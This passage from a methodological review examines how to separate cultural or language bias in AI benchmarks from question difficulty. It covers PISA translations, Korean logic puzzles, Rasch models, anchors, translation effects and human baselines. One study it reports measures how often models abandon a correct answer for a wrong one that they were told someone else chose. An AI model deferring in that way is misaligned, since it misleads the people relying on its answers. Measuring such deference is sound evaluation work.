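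Translating a factual question can also change whether a model recalls the answer. Of the questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash answered correctly in English or the local language, it answered only 46% correctly in both. The three best models scored 3 to 6 points higher on average in the local language than in English, even though models usually handle English best. Facts about a place are probably easier to recall in the language of the training text that contained them. A model may therefore score poorly on American facts translated into Khmer because it can't recall in Khmer what it learned in English, even if it understands the question.

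### School questions in 43 languages

Questions that include all the information needed to answer them avoid most of this problem. *mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026) uses 25 multiple-choice questions from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, in the official translations into 43 languages. Fourteen test reading comprehension and 11 test mathematics. Each model answered every question five times, giving 125 answers per language.

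The table shows how much accuracy varied between languages. The last column estimates the range that chance alone would produce if a model were equally good in all 43 languages and its answers were independent.

| Model | Average | Lowest language | Highest language | Range in points | Range expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, high reasoning effort | 96.6% | 88.0% | 100% | 12.0 | 7 |
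| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 95.7% | 90.4% | 100% | 9.6 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.5% | 80.0% | 94.4% | 14.4 | 13 |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 78.9% | 73.6% | 84.8% | 11.2 | 16 |

Only Claude Opus clearly varies more than chance would predict. The estimates of chance variation are somewhat too high, because models get some questions right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. Some of the smaller differences may be real, but there is little sign of the large gaps that *Global PIQA* found. One reason is that PISA's languages are mostly national languages with plenty of text online. The questions are also public, so the models may have seen them in training.

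Greek was the lowest-scoring language for Claude Opus and tied for lowest for GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort. Both models may be weaker in Greek, or a few questions may be harder in the Greek translation. Because there are so few questions, each one that a model always misses lowers its accuracy by 4 points, and three such questions would explain Claude's 88%.

Difficulty had a larger effect than language. PISA assigns each question an official level, and accuracy fell sharply at the top levels. These figures combine all the reasoning settings:

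| PISA level | Number of questions | Claude | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 10 | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| 3–4 | 6 | 99.1% | 93.9% |
| 5–6 | 9 | 80.0% | 75.6% |

Suppose one country's exam has 25% of its questions at levels 5–6 and another's has 75%, with the rest at levels 1–2. GPT-5.1 would score about 12 points lower on the second exam even if it were equally good in both languages. That difference is larger than the gap between its best and worst languages, out of 43, at either reasoning setting in the first table. Some of the effect of level may be an effect of subject, since both models scored about 13 points lower in mathematics than in reading.

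Sapenov and Savelka also tested versions made with Google Translate and found that accuracy was no lower than with the official translations. In MultiLoKo, by contrast, machine translation lowered every model's average score by 2% to 34% relative to human translation. A model can use the rest of a long reading passage and the answer options to work around a badly translated word, but one mistranslated name can make a one-line factual question impossible to answer.

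### Puzzles tuned to a reference model

Test designers can also set the difficulty of the questions directly. In *NOLLI*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) wrote programs that generate logic puzzles in English and Korean, each with a single solution. They gave 100 puzzles at a time to a fixed reference model, Gemini 3 Flash, and adjusted the programs' settings until its accuracy was within 10 percentage points of 75% for easy puzzles, 50% for medium ones and 25% for hard ones.

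Eight of the 15 puzzle types, including Sudoku and Minesweeper, work the same way in English and Korean. For these, the researchers tuned the settings in English and used them unchanged in Korean, so the method did not force the scores to match. The scores still matched closely, with Gemini 3 Flash averaging 52.4% in English and 52.5% in Korean. Among the 12 other models that scored above 3% overall, the gap ranged from 2.7 points in favor of Korean to 5.0 points in favor of English.

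Failing to find a difference is weak evidence of equality, because a small study can miss one. Choi and colleagues therefore chose a margin of 10 points in advance and tested whether each model's gap between English and Korean was smaller than that. With 2,400 puzzles in each language, the gap was within the margin for all 12 models. The margin is wide enough that a real gap of 5 points would pass. Still, the result shows that switching from English to Korean need not make much difference when a puzzle requires no local knowledge.

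The results were very different for puzzles that depend on the Korean script. Korean writing groups letters into syllable blocks, so a model solving the Korean cipher puzzle has to split the blocks into letters, decode them and put the blocks back together. The English puzzle doesn't involve splitting or rebuilding blocks, so the researchers tuned the two versions separately.

| Model | English cipher | Korean cipher | Gap in points |
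|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (reference) | 51.0% | 54.7% | −3.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.3% | 93.7% | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 69.3% | 23.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 35.3% | 0.0% | 35.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74.3% | 5.7% | 68.7 |

If Gemini 3 Flash is used to estimate difficulty, the two versions are about equally hard, so all of DeepSeek's 69-point gap looks like a weakness in Korean. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the reference, about a third of the gap would appear to come from a difference in difficulty.

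In a follow-up experiment, Choi and colleagues gave the 12 models letters that were already separated, and the models shifted them correctly 98% of the time on average. When the models had to split the syllables first, accuracy fell to 27%. Koreans type these letters one by one, so splitting a syllable is easy for most of them. If difficulty means difficulty for local people, most of the gap reflects a weakness of the models. The models' trouble with Korean is also specific to this kind of task. In an arithmetic puzzle where the same letters only stand for digits, six of the 12 models did better in Korean than in English.

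A puzzle about Korean family terms, which exists only in Korean, caused a different problem. The model reads a conversation about a family photo and works out what to call one of the relatives. All 12 models did worse on this puzzle than on the Korean versions of the translated puzzles. GPT-5.5, the strongest model overall, got 45.7% right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got 69.0%, so here too overall strength is a poor guide to choosing a reference model. The conversations also contain a lot of irrelevant talk, so vocabulary may not be the only difficulty.

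*NOLLI* suggests that matching visible features, such as a question's length or the number of steps it takes, would be a poor way to match difficulty between countries. In seven of the 15 types of puzzle, the hard puzzles were no larger than the easy ones by the most obvious measure of size. The hard family puzzles involve a chain of only two or three relations, compared with four or five in the easy ones, but they have far more irrelevant conversation and more relatives whose titles are easy to confuse. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy was 77% on the easy family puzzles and 31% on the hard ones. Hard Sudoku puzzles use the same grid as easy ones but start with fewer numbers filled in.

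Tuning to a model's scores worked better, at least for ranking puzzles by difficulty. Across the 12 models and all the puzzles, accuracy fell at each step from easy to medium to hard in 85% of cases. The level of difficulty was much less consistent across models. When the researchers retuned the Korean cipher to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it solved 73% of the easy puzzles, while Gemini 3 Flash solved 98% of them and Qwen3.5-27B only 11%. One model's scores can thus be a fair guide to which questions are harder for another model but a poor guide to how much harder they are, which is what subtracting a reference model's gap from a target's depends on.

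## Estimating difficulty from many models at once

Researchers can replace the single reference model with a pool of models, which reduces the effect of any one model's quirks. A question that most models in the pool get wrong is probably hard for language models in general. The simplest method counts how many models answer each question correctly. A more elaborate method fits a statistical model, usually the Rasch model, to all the answers together.

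### Counting correct answers

*CulturalTeaming* (Chiu, Jiang et al., 2024) used such counts to grade the questions in a forerunner of CulturalBench, a set of 252 multiple-choice questions about 34 cultures. It called a question easy if seven to nine of its nine models answered correctly (68 questions), medium if three to six did (103) and hard if two or fewer did (81). Students in workshops tried to write questions that GPT-3.5 would get wrong, and revised each one after seeing the model's answer. The revisions also made the questions harder for GPT-4, whose accuracy fell from 61% to 50% by the tenth revision, so questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others.

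Counting how many models answer a question correctly doesn't show why it is hard. Chiu and colleagues looked at hard questions that only GPT-4 had answered correctly and found that many had a complicated structure or options that were only slightly wrong. One question asks what counts as vegetarian in India, and the correct answer is that all three listed definitions apply.

*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* counts only the models other than the target. For target model m and question i, the score is:

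score(m, i) = number of other models that answered question i correctly / number of other models

The study tested four models. For each target model, it gave every question a difficulty score, which is the share of the other three models that answered correctly, so a high score means an easy question. The score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A question is easy if all three models got it right, medium if one or two did, and hard if none did. The models' answers are moderately correlated, so the score is informative about how hard a question is for the target model, but it is coarse because it uses only three answers.

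The average of these scores over a set of questions is the other models' average accuracy on that set. The four models average 48% on the Indian-language questions and 62% on the English ones, so the Indian-language questions count as 14 points harder, whatever the cause of the gap. A pool therefore has the same weakness as a single reference model, except that the difficulty estimates reflect the pool's average bias instead of one model's.

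The study used the three tiers to compare how often models gave up a correct answer for a wrong one that they were told someone else had chosen. On easy questions, they switched 6.6% of the time in English and 16.1% in the Indian languages. On hard questions, the rates were 27.8% and 44.8%. Difficulty, as measured by the count, doesn't explain the gap between the English and Indian-language questions. But questions within a tier can still differ in difficulty, and the English rate for hard questions has a 95% confidence interval from about 14% to 42%.

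### Fitting a Rasch model

Counts are only comparable if the same models answer every question. A question that five weak models attempted will look harder than one that five strong models attempted. The Rasch model allows for this by estimating each model's ability along with each question's difficulty. Its formula, log-odds = ability − difficulty, gives the chance of a right answer as:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

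A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 0 and a 27% chance if the difficulty is 2. To fit the formula, a program guesses every ability and difficulty, then calculates the chance of each right or wrong answer the models gave. It multiplies these chances together and adjusts the guesses to make the product as large as possible.

*Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (Zeileis, 2024) describes a problem with joint maximum likelihood, which estimates all the abilities and difficulties together. This method can give the wrong answer even with unlimited data, because every new test-taker adds another ability to estimate. Marginal maximum likelihood avoids the problem by assuming that abilities follow a normal distribution. Conditional maximum likelihood avoids it by comparing test-takers with the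 same total score, so that ability cancels out.

For example, suppose 80 models each get exactly one of two questions right, 60 the first and 20 the second. The ratio is 3 to 1, so the second question is harder by the logarithm of 3, or 1.10, regardless of the models' abilities. Joint estimation would give 2.20, twice the correct figure. The error shrinks as the number of questions grows.

The analyst also has to fix a zero point by convention, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change any model's chance of answering a question correctly.

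When every model has answered every question, the Rasch model puts the questions in exactly the same order as a simple count of correct answers, because it uses only how many questions each model got right and how many models got each question right. Zhang and colleagues likewise found a rank correlation of 0.9999 between models' estimated abilities and their plain accuracy. The Rasch model adds a log-odds scale and can handle missing answers, but it adds no information about why a whole set of questions has low scores.

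### Local knowledge in English and the local language

*The Masked Advantage* is the largest study to apply the Rasch model to this kind of question. Zhang and colleagues tested 79 language models in 13 languages other than English to find out whether models recall facts about a local culture better when asked in the local language or in English. Accuracy alone can't settle this, because a model may recall a fact about Greece more easily in Greek but also understand Greek less well.

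The researchers used two pools of multiple-choice questions. The first has 2,058 questions that need no cultural knowledge, from Global MMLU, a translated version of MMLU. The second has 6,093 questions about local culture, mostly from local exams. The number per language ranges from 73 for Japanese to 1,000 each for Chinese, Hindi and Korean. Claude Sonnet 4 translated the local questions into English, and native speakers removed bad translations and questions that didn't depend on local knowledge. The researchers estimated a separate ability for each model on each pool in each language.

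A model's global gap is its ability in the local language minus its ability in English, measured on questions without cultural content. Its local gap is the same difference measured on questions about the local culture. The knowledge gap is the local gap minus the global gap, which is meant to exclude the model's general command of the language. The table shows average gaps in log-odds, with the languages ordered from least to best resourced.

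| Languages | Global gap | Local gap | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | 0.22 | 0.77 |

In the main results, every model did better on questions without cultural content in English than in any other language. The average global gap was −0.79, about the difference between 70% in English and 51% in the local language. On questions about local culture, English had a much smaller advantage or none. The knowledge gap was therefore positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language, including many where the model scored higher in English. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a low score in the local language often reflects poor command of that language rather than a lack of cultural knowledge.

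The knowledge gap only compares two ways of asking about the same place, so a large gap doesn't mean that a model knows a lot about the country. Telugu and Nepali have the largest average gap, but this isn't evidence that models know more about Nepal than about France.

Models tend to have a larger knowledge gap in the language of the region where they were built:

| Origin of models | Language | Home models' knowledge gap | Other models' knowledge gap | Number of home models |
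|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Chinese | 1.44 | 0.74 | 6 |
| United Arab Emirates | Arabic | 1.25 | 0.65 | 2 |
| France | French | 1.05 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Europe as a whole | French, Polish, Dutch, Greek | 0.64 | 0.64 | 2 |

The comparisons include few home models, and models from the same company are not independent evidence. Still, the Chinese and Arabic differences are large and suggest that developers' choice of training text affects which local facts a model can recall. Further training in a language has less consistent effects. Zhang and colleagues tested five models adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic. All five did better on local questions in the local language than in English, but only the Greek and Polish ones had a larger knowledge gap than general models.

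Translation could account for part of the knowledge gap. The questions without cultural content were written in English and translated into the local language, while the local questions were written in the local language and translated into English. If translation makes questions harder, it lowers the global gap and raises the local gap, so the two effects add up when one gap is subtracted from the other. The knowledge gap averages about 0.75 over the 13 languages, so to explain all of it, translation would have to increase difficulty by about 0.38 in each direction, enough to lower a score from 70% to about 62%.

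An effect of that size seems unlikely after native speakers removed the bad translations, but a smaller one is quite possible. Models may also have seen the original questions during training, whereas the English versions of the local questions were new. This too would favor the original language in both pools. The differences by model origin are harder to attribute to translation, because all the models answered the same translations. However, Chinese developers may have trained on more Chinese exam questions.

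The 98% figure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all the models answered the same questions in a given language. A question set that happened to favor the local language would raise the knowledge gap for every model at once, so the study is closer to 13 separate comparisons than to hundreds.

### Why separate pools have no common scale

Zhang and colleagues say that the Rasch model puts the two pools on a common scale, so that abilities on harder and easier questions are comparable. The formula in their appendix doesn't achieve this. The log-odds of a right answer to a local question equal the model's ability on local questions minus the question's difficulty. Neither number appears anywhere in the formula for the other pool. An analyst can therefore add any constant c to all the abilities and difficulties in the local pool without changing the fit:

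(ability on local questions + c) − (difficulty of local question + c) = ability − difficulty

Each of the two pools has its own free constant, but the appendix accounts for only one. It sets the average difficulty of all questions to zero and states that the solution is then unique. That constraint still leaves one constant free. Suppose the analyst raises the difficulty of all 6,093 local questions by 1, lowers that of the 2,058 others by 2.96, and shifts the abilities in each pool by the same amounts. The average difficulty is still zero and every predicted chance is unchanged, yet every model now looks 3.96 better at local questions relative to the others. The program's starting values and search path determine which of these solutions it reports.

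This problem does not affect the three gaps, because each one compares languages within a single pool, so the constant cancels. The gaps still depend on the researchers' assumption that translation leaves difficulty unchanged.

The appendix's notation also gives each model a single English ability for all 6,093 local questions, rather than one for each culture. If the abilities were estimated this way, a Chinese model's answers in Chinese about China were compared with its English ability averaged over 13 cultures. A Chinese model that knew more about China in both languages would then have too large a local gap, and part of the home advantage would come from knowledge of the subject rather than the language. Estimating a separate English ability for each culture would avoid this.

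Question difficulty does not cancel out in a comparison between two countries' questions. In a Rasch fit with a separate ability for each country, "GPT-4 on Peru" and "GPT-4 on Italy" are in effect two test-takers who took different tests. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* (Linacre, 2013) gives a simple example. Persons A and B answer questions 1 and 2, persons C and D answer questions 3 and 4, and each person gets one right. All four are equally able if the two pairs of questions are equally hard, but we can't tell from the answers whether they are.

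Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a help page for the Rasch program Facets, lists three ways to connect such data, each of which adds an assumption. Applied to countries, they are:

- The two sets of questions are equally hard on average. The whole gap is then bias.
- The test-takers are equally able on average. The average model's gap is then entirely difficulty, and only departures from the average count as bias.
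- Experts choose one test-taker from each group and treat the two as equally able. For language models, this amounts to choosing an even-handed reference model.

Scores from CulturalTeaming show how much the estimated bias depends on the choice of assumption. All nine models did better on its 16 questions about American culture than on its 80 about Chinese culture. The last two columns show each model's bias toward American culture, in log-odds, under the first two assumptions.

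| Model | American questions | Chinese questions | Bias if the sets are equally hard | Bias if the average model is even-handed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 81.2% | 67.5% | 0.73 | −0.18 |
| Mistral Large | 81.2% | 55.0% | 1.26 | 0.35 |
| Yi (34B) | 68.8% | 41.2% | 1.15 | 0.23 |
| Llama (70B) | 43.8% | 41.2% | 0.11 | −0.81 |

GPT-4 Turbo is clearly biased toward American culture under the first assumption and slightly biased toward Chinese culture under the second. The differences between models are the same in both columns. Yi, for example, leans about 0.4 further toward American culture than GPT-4 Turbo. This is surprising for a Chinese model, though Chiu and colleagues suspect that asking the questions in English put it at a disadvantage. With only 16 American questions, each gap has a standard error of about 0.6, so the figures illustrate the method but are weak evidence about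 these models.

An analyst won't run into this ambiguity when fitting an ordinary Rasch model to a whole benchmark, with a single ability for each language model. Every language model has answered questions about every country, so the data are connected and the program gives no warning. But giving each language model a single ability makes the second assumption in another form. If all the language models know little about Chad, the estimated difficulty of questions about it will be high.

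### Anchors and shared questions

Test developers usually connect tests taken by two groups with an anchor, a question that they expect to be equally hard for both. Zeileis shows how much the choice of anchor can affect the results, using a mathematics exam that 729 students took at the University of Innsbruck. Two groups sat the exam one after the other, with 13 questions on the same topics but partly different content. Almost all the other questions seemed to differ in difficulty between the groups when the first question was the anchor, but only three clearly did when the tenth was used instead.

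The second result is more believable, because the tenth question asked both groups to solve the same kind of linear equations with different numbers. Zeileis concludes that the second group had somewhat harder questions. It is hard to think of a similar question that would be equally difficult for two countries. Even "What is the capital?" varies in difficulty, because models' training data contains far more about Rome than about N'Djamena.

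International school tests rely on a weaker assumption than a single anchor requires. PISA puts mostly the same questions to pupils in every country, but some questions may be unusually hard in some countries because of the language or the curriculum. If the statistical model lets the difficulty of every question vary freely by country, the result is ambiguous in the way Bechger and colleagues described.

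*Accounting for Measurement Bias* (Ouyang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) resolves this by assuming that most of the adjustments are zero. It shows that the data then determine a single solution, without the anchor questions having to be named in advance. The paper applies the method to PISA 2022 data covering 169 questions and 277,138 students from 37 countries. The assumption is reasonable for PISA because its developers review questions for fairness between countries.

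An unparallel benchmark has no shared questions, so the corresponding assumption would have to be about the models. If most models were equally good on both countries, the most common accuracy gap between the countries would measure the difference in difficulty. This assumption might hold for two countries that are equally prominent in training text, but it would fail for the United States and Ethiopia, because most models are probably weaker on Ethiopia.

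### Whether questions keep their difficulty in translation

Dhar and colleagues tested whether questions keep the same order of difficulty when translated. They used about 100 models with fewer than 20 billion parameters and two translated benchmarks, MGSM (arithmetic problems) and Global MMLU. They fitted a separate Rasch model in each language and used Kendall's W to measure how closely the languages' difficulty rankings agreed. W is 1 if the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

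| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per language | 250 | 400 |
| Languages | 11 | 7 |
| Agreement on difficulty (Kendall's W) | 0.54 | 0.51 to 0.66, depending on subject |
| Share of tested questions with DIF relative to English | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range of that share between languages | 34% to 63% | 21% to 69% |
| Average size of the shift in difficulty, in log-odds | 1.14 | 1.50 |

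Translation partly preserves a question's difficulty. When the 250 MGSM questions were ranked by difficulty in each language, a question's rank had an average standard deviation of 48 places across languages, compared with about 70 if the rankings had been unrelated. Agreement varied widely between pairs of languages, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between German and Russian but 0.19 between French and Telugu. Some of the disagreement is noise, because 100 models give only an approximate difficulty for each question.

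The researchers tested for differential item functioning (DIF), which here means that translation made a question harder or easier relative to the rest of the set. For each language, they used the quarter of questions with the most stable ranks as anchors to align the difficulty scale with the English one, then tested the remaining questions. Averaged over both benchmarks, the shifts in difficulty correspond to a change of about 22 percentage points in the chance of a right answer, or 38 points for the questions with significant DIF. Swahili had the most such questions on Global MMLU and tied with Telugu for the most on MGSM.

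The average shifts somewhat overstate the effect of translation, because random error also moves the estimates and the average ignores the direction of each shift. Random error is probably larger on Global MMLU, where the average shift was larger than on MGSM but fewer questions shifted significantly.

Dhar and colleagues recommend treating science and technology questions as more stable than those in other subjects, because their difficulty rankings agreed better across languages. Yet these questions had the highest rate of DIF on Global MMLU, at 45%, compared with 24% for the humanities. Questions can stay in roughly the same order of difficulty while many of them become measurably easier or harder, so an analyst shouldn't assume that a translated science question has kept its difficulty.

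More complex versions of IRT don't solve the problem. Dhar and colleagues also estimated how sharply each question separates strong models from weak ones, which the Rasch model assumes is the same for all questions. On MGSM, agreement between languages on this measure was only 0.19. If questions about local culture separate models less sharply than other questions, gaps in ability will look smaller on them, and the knowledge gap will be calculated by subtracting quantities on different scales.

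Zhang and colleagues assume that a translated question keeps its difficulty. These findings show that the assumption is clearly false for individual questions, but the error matters less for the language gaps, which are averages over many questions, because shifts in opposite directions largely cancel. If the shifts had no overall direction and were as large as those on MGSM, they would add a standard error of only about 0.03 to an average over 2,058 questions and about 0.17 to the average over the 73 Japanese questions. Even the larger figure is well below the typical knowledge gap of 0.75.

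A shift in one direction would not cancel. If translation made every question harder by 0.4, the models would seem less able in that language. The DIF test misses shifts that affect a whole set, so the models' answers can't show whether translation changes difficulty on average. Zhang and colleagues' results depend most on this part of the assumption.

Comparing individual questions is riskier than comparing averages. If an analyst rates the difficulty of questions from models' answers in English, then uses those ratings to match questions in Telugu, the matched questions will often differ in difficulty. Estimating difficulty from answers in the language in which the target model is tested is safer, although any weakness that the whole pool of models shares will still count as difficulty.

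## Human answers as an independent measure of difficulty

Every estimate of difficulty so far has come from language models, so a weakness that all of them share is mistaken for difficulty. Answers from a country's residents don't have this problem. If every model does badly on a set of questions about Egypt but most Egyptians answer them correctly, the questions are easy for Egyptians, and the models lack knowledge that is common in Egypt.

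Residents can take the place of the reference model in the subtraction. Suppose that people in country A answer the questions about A, and people in country B answer those about B. In log-odds:

target's gap − residents' gap = target's bias − (ability of A's residents − ability of B's residents)

Suppose a model scores 70% on questions about country A and 50% on questions about country B, while residents of each country score 90% on the questions about their own. The whole gap of 0.85 in log-odds is then bias, provided the two groups have equal ability, meaning that they know their own countries equally well. That assumption is also hard to verify, but researchers can choose whom to test and match the groups by age and schooling. They have no such control over what a commercial reference model learned.

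### Questions that most residents can answer

CulturalBench groups its questions by country or region and uses human answers to select them. Contributors wrote the questions with an AI helper and, as in the benchmark's forerunner, revised them after seeing a language model's answers. For each country, Chiu and colleagues then recruited five nationals who had mainly lived there before age 18. These annotators could select several options, reject them all or say they didn't know. The researchers kept a question only if at least four of the five selected the same option, which cut the set from over 3,000 questions to 1,696.

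The filter removes questions that most of the annotators couldn't answer, whichever country the questions are about. People answered 92.4% of the remaining questions correctly. The 29 models scored between 28.7% and 61.4% on the hard version of the test, where a model must judge each of the four options separately and get all four right. People saw the options together, as in the ordinary multiple-choice version, where OpenAI's o1 scored 89.6%. So most of the apparent gap between people and the best model comes from the format.

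The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The averages over all 29 models in this table, some of them calculated here from the published scores, show the weak regions that the paper reports:

| Region | Hard: average | Hard: GPT-4o | Hard: o1 | Multiple choice: average | Multiple choice: o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 57.9% | 71.9% | 57.9% | 81.1% | 86.0% |
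| South America | 41.5% | 57.1% | 51.3% | 76.2% | 90.5% |
| North Africa | 38.2% | 54.7% | 54.7% | 76.8% | 90.7% |
| Middle East | 37.8% | 49.1% | 58.5% | 74.1% | 87.7% |

Many models, but not all, score lower on the Middle East than on North America. On the hard version, the gap is 20 points for the average model, 23 for GPT-4o and zero for o1. With GPT-4o as the reference, the Middle Eastern questions look harder and the average model looks unbiased, but with o1 as the reference, all 20 points look like bias. The annotators' votes support the second reading because they show that the Middle Eastern questions are not obscure to people from the region.

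The votes don't rule out difficulty as the explanation, because when human accuracy is close to 100%, a small difference between groups of people can correspond to a large difference in model accuracy. The average model's gap between North America and the Middle East is 0.82 in log-odds. If North Americans scored 95% on their questions and people from the Middle East scored 89% on theirs, the human gap would be just as large. Both figures are compatible with an overall human accuracy of 92.4% and with the four-out-of-five rule. Ruling out difficulty would require precise measurements of human accuracy for each region.

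The filter also makes questions look easier than they are. If only 60% of a country's people know an answer, there is still a 34% chance that at least four of five randomly chosen residents will get it right, and in those cases the five would average 85%. If the 92.4% comes from the same votes that selected the questions, a new group of residents would probably score lower, and testing such a group would avoid the problem.

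Some features of the questions could make them harder for models without making them harder for residents:

- An option that three of the five annotators selected counts as false in the hard version, because it falls short of four votes. A model that accepts it is marked wrong even though most of the annotators agreed with it. Regions where customs vary more may have more such options.
- The instructions encouraged contributors to use answers that are right in the United States as wrong options for other countries. This trap catches models that assume American customs, but it can't work in questions about the United States.
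- The set includes 142 questions with more than one correct answer. Compared with the other questions, human accuracy on them was 6 points lower, the average model's 29 points lower and o1's 46 points lower.

The American trap exposes a real bias but makes it look larger than it would in questions that weren't written to fool a model. The questions with several correct answers show a different weakness, which Chiu and colleagues attribute to models settling on a single likely answer. That tendency may have little to do with their knowledge of a country.

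### Low scores in Mandarin

*Global PIQA*, which groups its questions by language variety, illustrates how to use a human check. Some models did unexpectedly badly on its locally written Mandarin questions, given the enormous amount of Mandarin text online. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, scored below 90%. One possible explanation was that the questions were confusing or had wrong answer keys.

A native speaker from the project, who had not written the questions, answered them without seeing the key. The speaker scored 95% on the simplified-character set and 93% on the traditional-character set. The questions were therefore not unusually hard for this speaker, which makes a weakness in the models more likely.

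The best model score on the translated questions is 100% in both forms of written Mandarin, so the language itself is probably not the obstacle. The best scores on the local Mandarin questions are now 94% and 90%. The few remaining errors most likely come from culture-specific references, which nearly all of the local questions contain.

Several groups of contributors ran similar checks on their own questions. Across 12 language varieties, 15 people averaged 95.1%, and none scored below 91%. The table compares some of their scores with the highest model score on the local questions.

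| Language variety | Native speakers | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Moroccan Arabic | 95% | 90% |
| Tamil | 95% | 91% |
| Mandarin, traditional characters | 93% | 90% |
| Mandarin, simplified characters | 95% | 94% |
| European Portuguese | 91%, 95% | 96% |
| Estonian | 95% | 99% |
| Macedonian | 92% | 100% |

The best model matches or beats the speakers in eight of the 12 varieties and scores below them in the first four in the table. With about 100 questions and one speaker per set, chance alone could explain any of these four gaps. The comparison also slightly favors the models. The project corrected questions after the speakers disagreed with the key, and each model score is the best of many.

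When people score 95%, some of their errors may come from faulty questions, because a speaker who disagrees with a wrong answer key is marked wrong. Each question also has only two options, so people who guess when unsure could score 95% by knowing about 90% of the answers, or 91% by knowing about 82%.

*Global PIQA* acknowledges that contributors who chose to test their questions on people may also have written better questions, so these results may not hold for the other languages.

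### Whether people and models find the same questions hard

If the same questions were hard for people and models, a strong model could replace human test-takers in estimating difficulty, which would save a lot of money. Models tend to miss the questions that PISA's officials rate as hardest, but evidence from other exams is less encouraging.

A country's yearly exams can test whether a stronger model's accuracy reflects question difficulty. The questions change each year while the syllabus and the pupils stay broadly similar, so a drop in pupils' results suggests a harder exam. A useful reference model should also do worse on that exam. *LLMzSzŁ* (Jassem, Ciesiółka and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison with Polish national exams and four open models from 2024.

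Pupils scored 43% on the middle-school exams in 2019, their worst result from 2015 to 2019. The models' average also fell sharply that year, to 30%. Jassem and colleagues see a similar trend in the two sets of results, but the similarity depends heavily on 2019. The models did best in 2017, at 42%, but pupils scored 47% that year, slightly lower than in 2015, 2016 and 2018.

On the high-school exams, pupils' scores fell in both biology and mathematics, but the models' scores alone would not have shown either decline. In biology, pupils' scores fell from 43% in 2015 to 26% in 2023, while the models' scores rose, reaching 77%. In mathematics, pupils' scores fell from 41% to 17%, while the models' scores stayed between 30% and 38%.

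This failure is inconclusive, because the pupils' scores include open questions that the models didn't answer. Jassem and colleagues suggest that the open questions in biology may have become harder. Changes in teaching or in who takes each exam could also have lowered pupils' scores. A better test would compare pupils and models on the multiple-choice questions alone.

*From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding* (Tang, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) compares people and models on 29 task types from five English-language exams, including the SAT and the GRE. The human scores are averages for five students who had recently prepared for at least one of the exams. The models reasoned step by step before answering.

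| Task | People | GPT-5 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT grammar and usage | 89.0% | 92.2% | 65.4% |
| GRE reading comprehension | 70.2% | 87.1% | 54.2% |
| GRE numeric entry | 73.7% | 33.9% | 30.1% |
| GMAT problem solving | 73.7% | 31.1% | 22.5% |
| GMAT integrated reasoning | 59.2% | 16.0% | 16.2% |

Across the 29 tasks, the rank correlation between human and GPT-5 accuracy, calculated here from the published scores, is about 0.7. The order of difficulty is therefore fairly similar for people and models, but the size of the gaps between tasks can differ greatly. The students did slightly better on numeric entry than on reading comprehension, while GPT-5 did 53 points worse. If one country's exam consisted of reading questions and another's of numeric ones, estimating difficulty from GPT-5's accuracy would make the numeric exam seem much harder, which it wasn't for these students.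 Current models are much better at mathematics, so this mismatch has probably shrunk.

A low model score may not even be a stable measure of how hard questions are for the model. Integrated reasoning questions combine text with tables. When Tang and colleagues told GPT-5 to match the text to the table before calculating, its accuracy on the same questions rose from 16.0% to 71.9%, surpassing the students' accuracy.

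### Asking a model how hard a question is

An analyst could also ask a model to rate how hard a question would be for people. Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) tested this in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, using 1,031 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national high-school exam. Millions of students take the exam each year, and its organizers use IRT to estimate each question's difficulty from the students' answers. The researchers translated the questions into English, replaced pictures with written descriptions and asked ten models to rate each question from 1 to 10.

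Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings had the highest rank correlation with the official difficulties, at 0.37. Every model underestimated difficulty on average, o3 by the most, at about 3 points, and most of the others by about 1. Giving every question the average rating would have produced a smaller typical error than any of the models did, but it would not have distinguished easy questions from hard ones.

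The models underestimated difficulty by different amounts in different subjects, and most in mathematics. A constant underestimate would cancel in a comparison between countries, but this uneven one would make an exam with more mathematics look easier than it is, relative to one with more language questions.

For cross-country comparisons, a model would also have to estimate difficulty for a particular population. Brant and colleagues added "students in" followed by one of seven countries, including Finland, Brazil and the Philippines, and asked four models to rate the same questions again. The average ratings differed by only about 0.35 points between countries. Only Llama 3's shifts corresponded to the countries' ranks in PISA reading, and Llama 3 was among the worst at ordering the questions by difficulty. The ENEM data can't establish the correct shifts, since all the official difficulties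 come from Brazilian students. Even so, the results give little reason to trust a model's estimates of how a question's difficulty differs between, for example, Peruvians and Italians.

Rating a question is a different task from answering it, so the ENEM results don't directly test the stronger-model check. Models' answers may be a better guide to difficulty. Brant and colleagues cite Liu, Bhandari and Pardos (2025), who fitted IRT to language models' answers and found that the difficulties estimated from a varied group of models correlated closely with those estimated from people. That supports using a varied pool of models instead of a single reference, at least for school subjects. It may not carry over to local customs, because residents can learn customs from daily life that nobody has written down for a model to learn.

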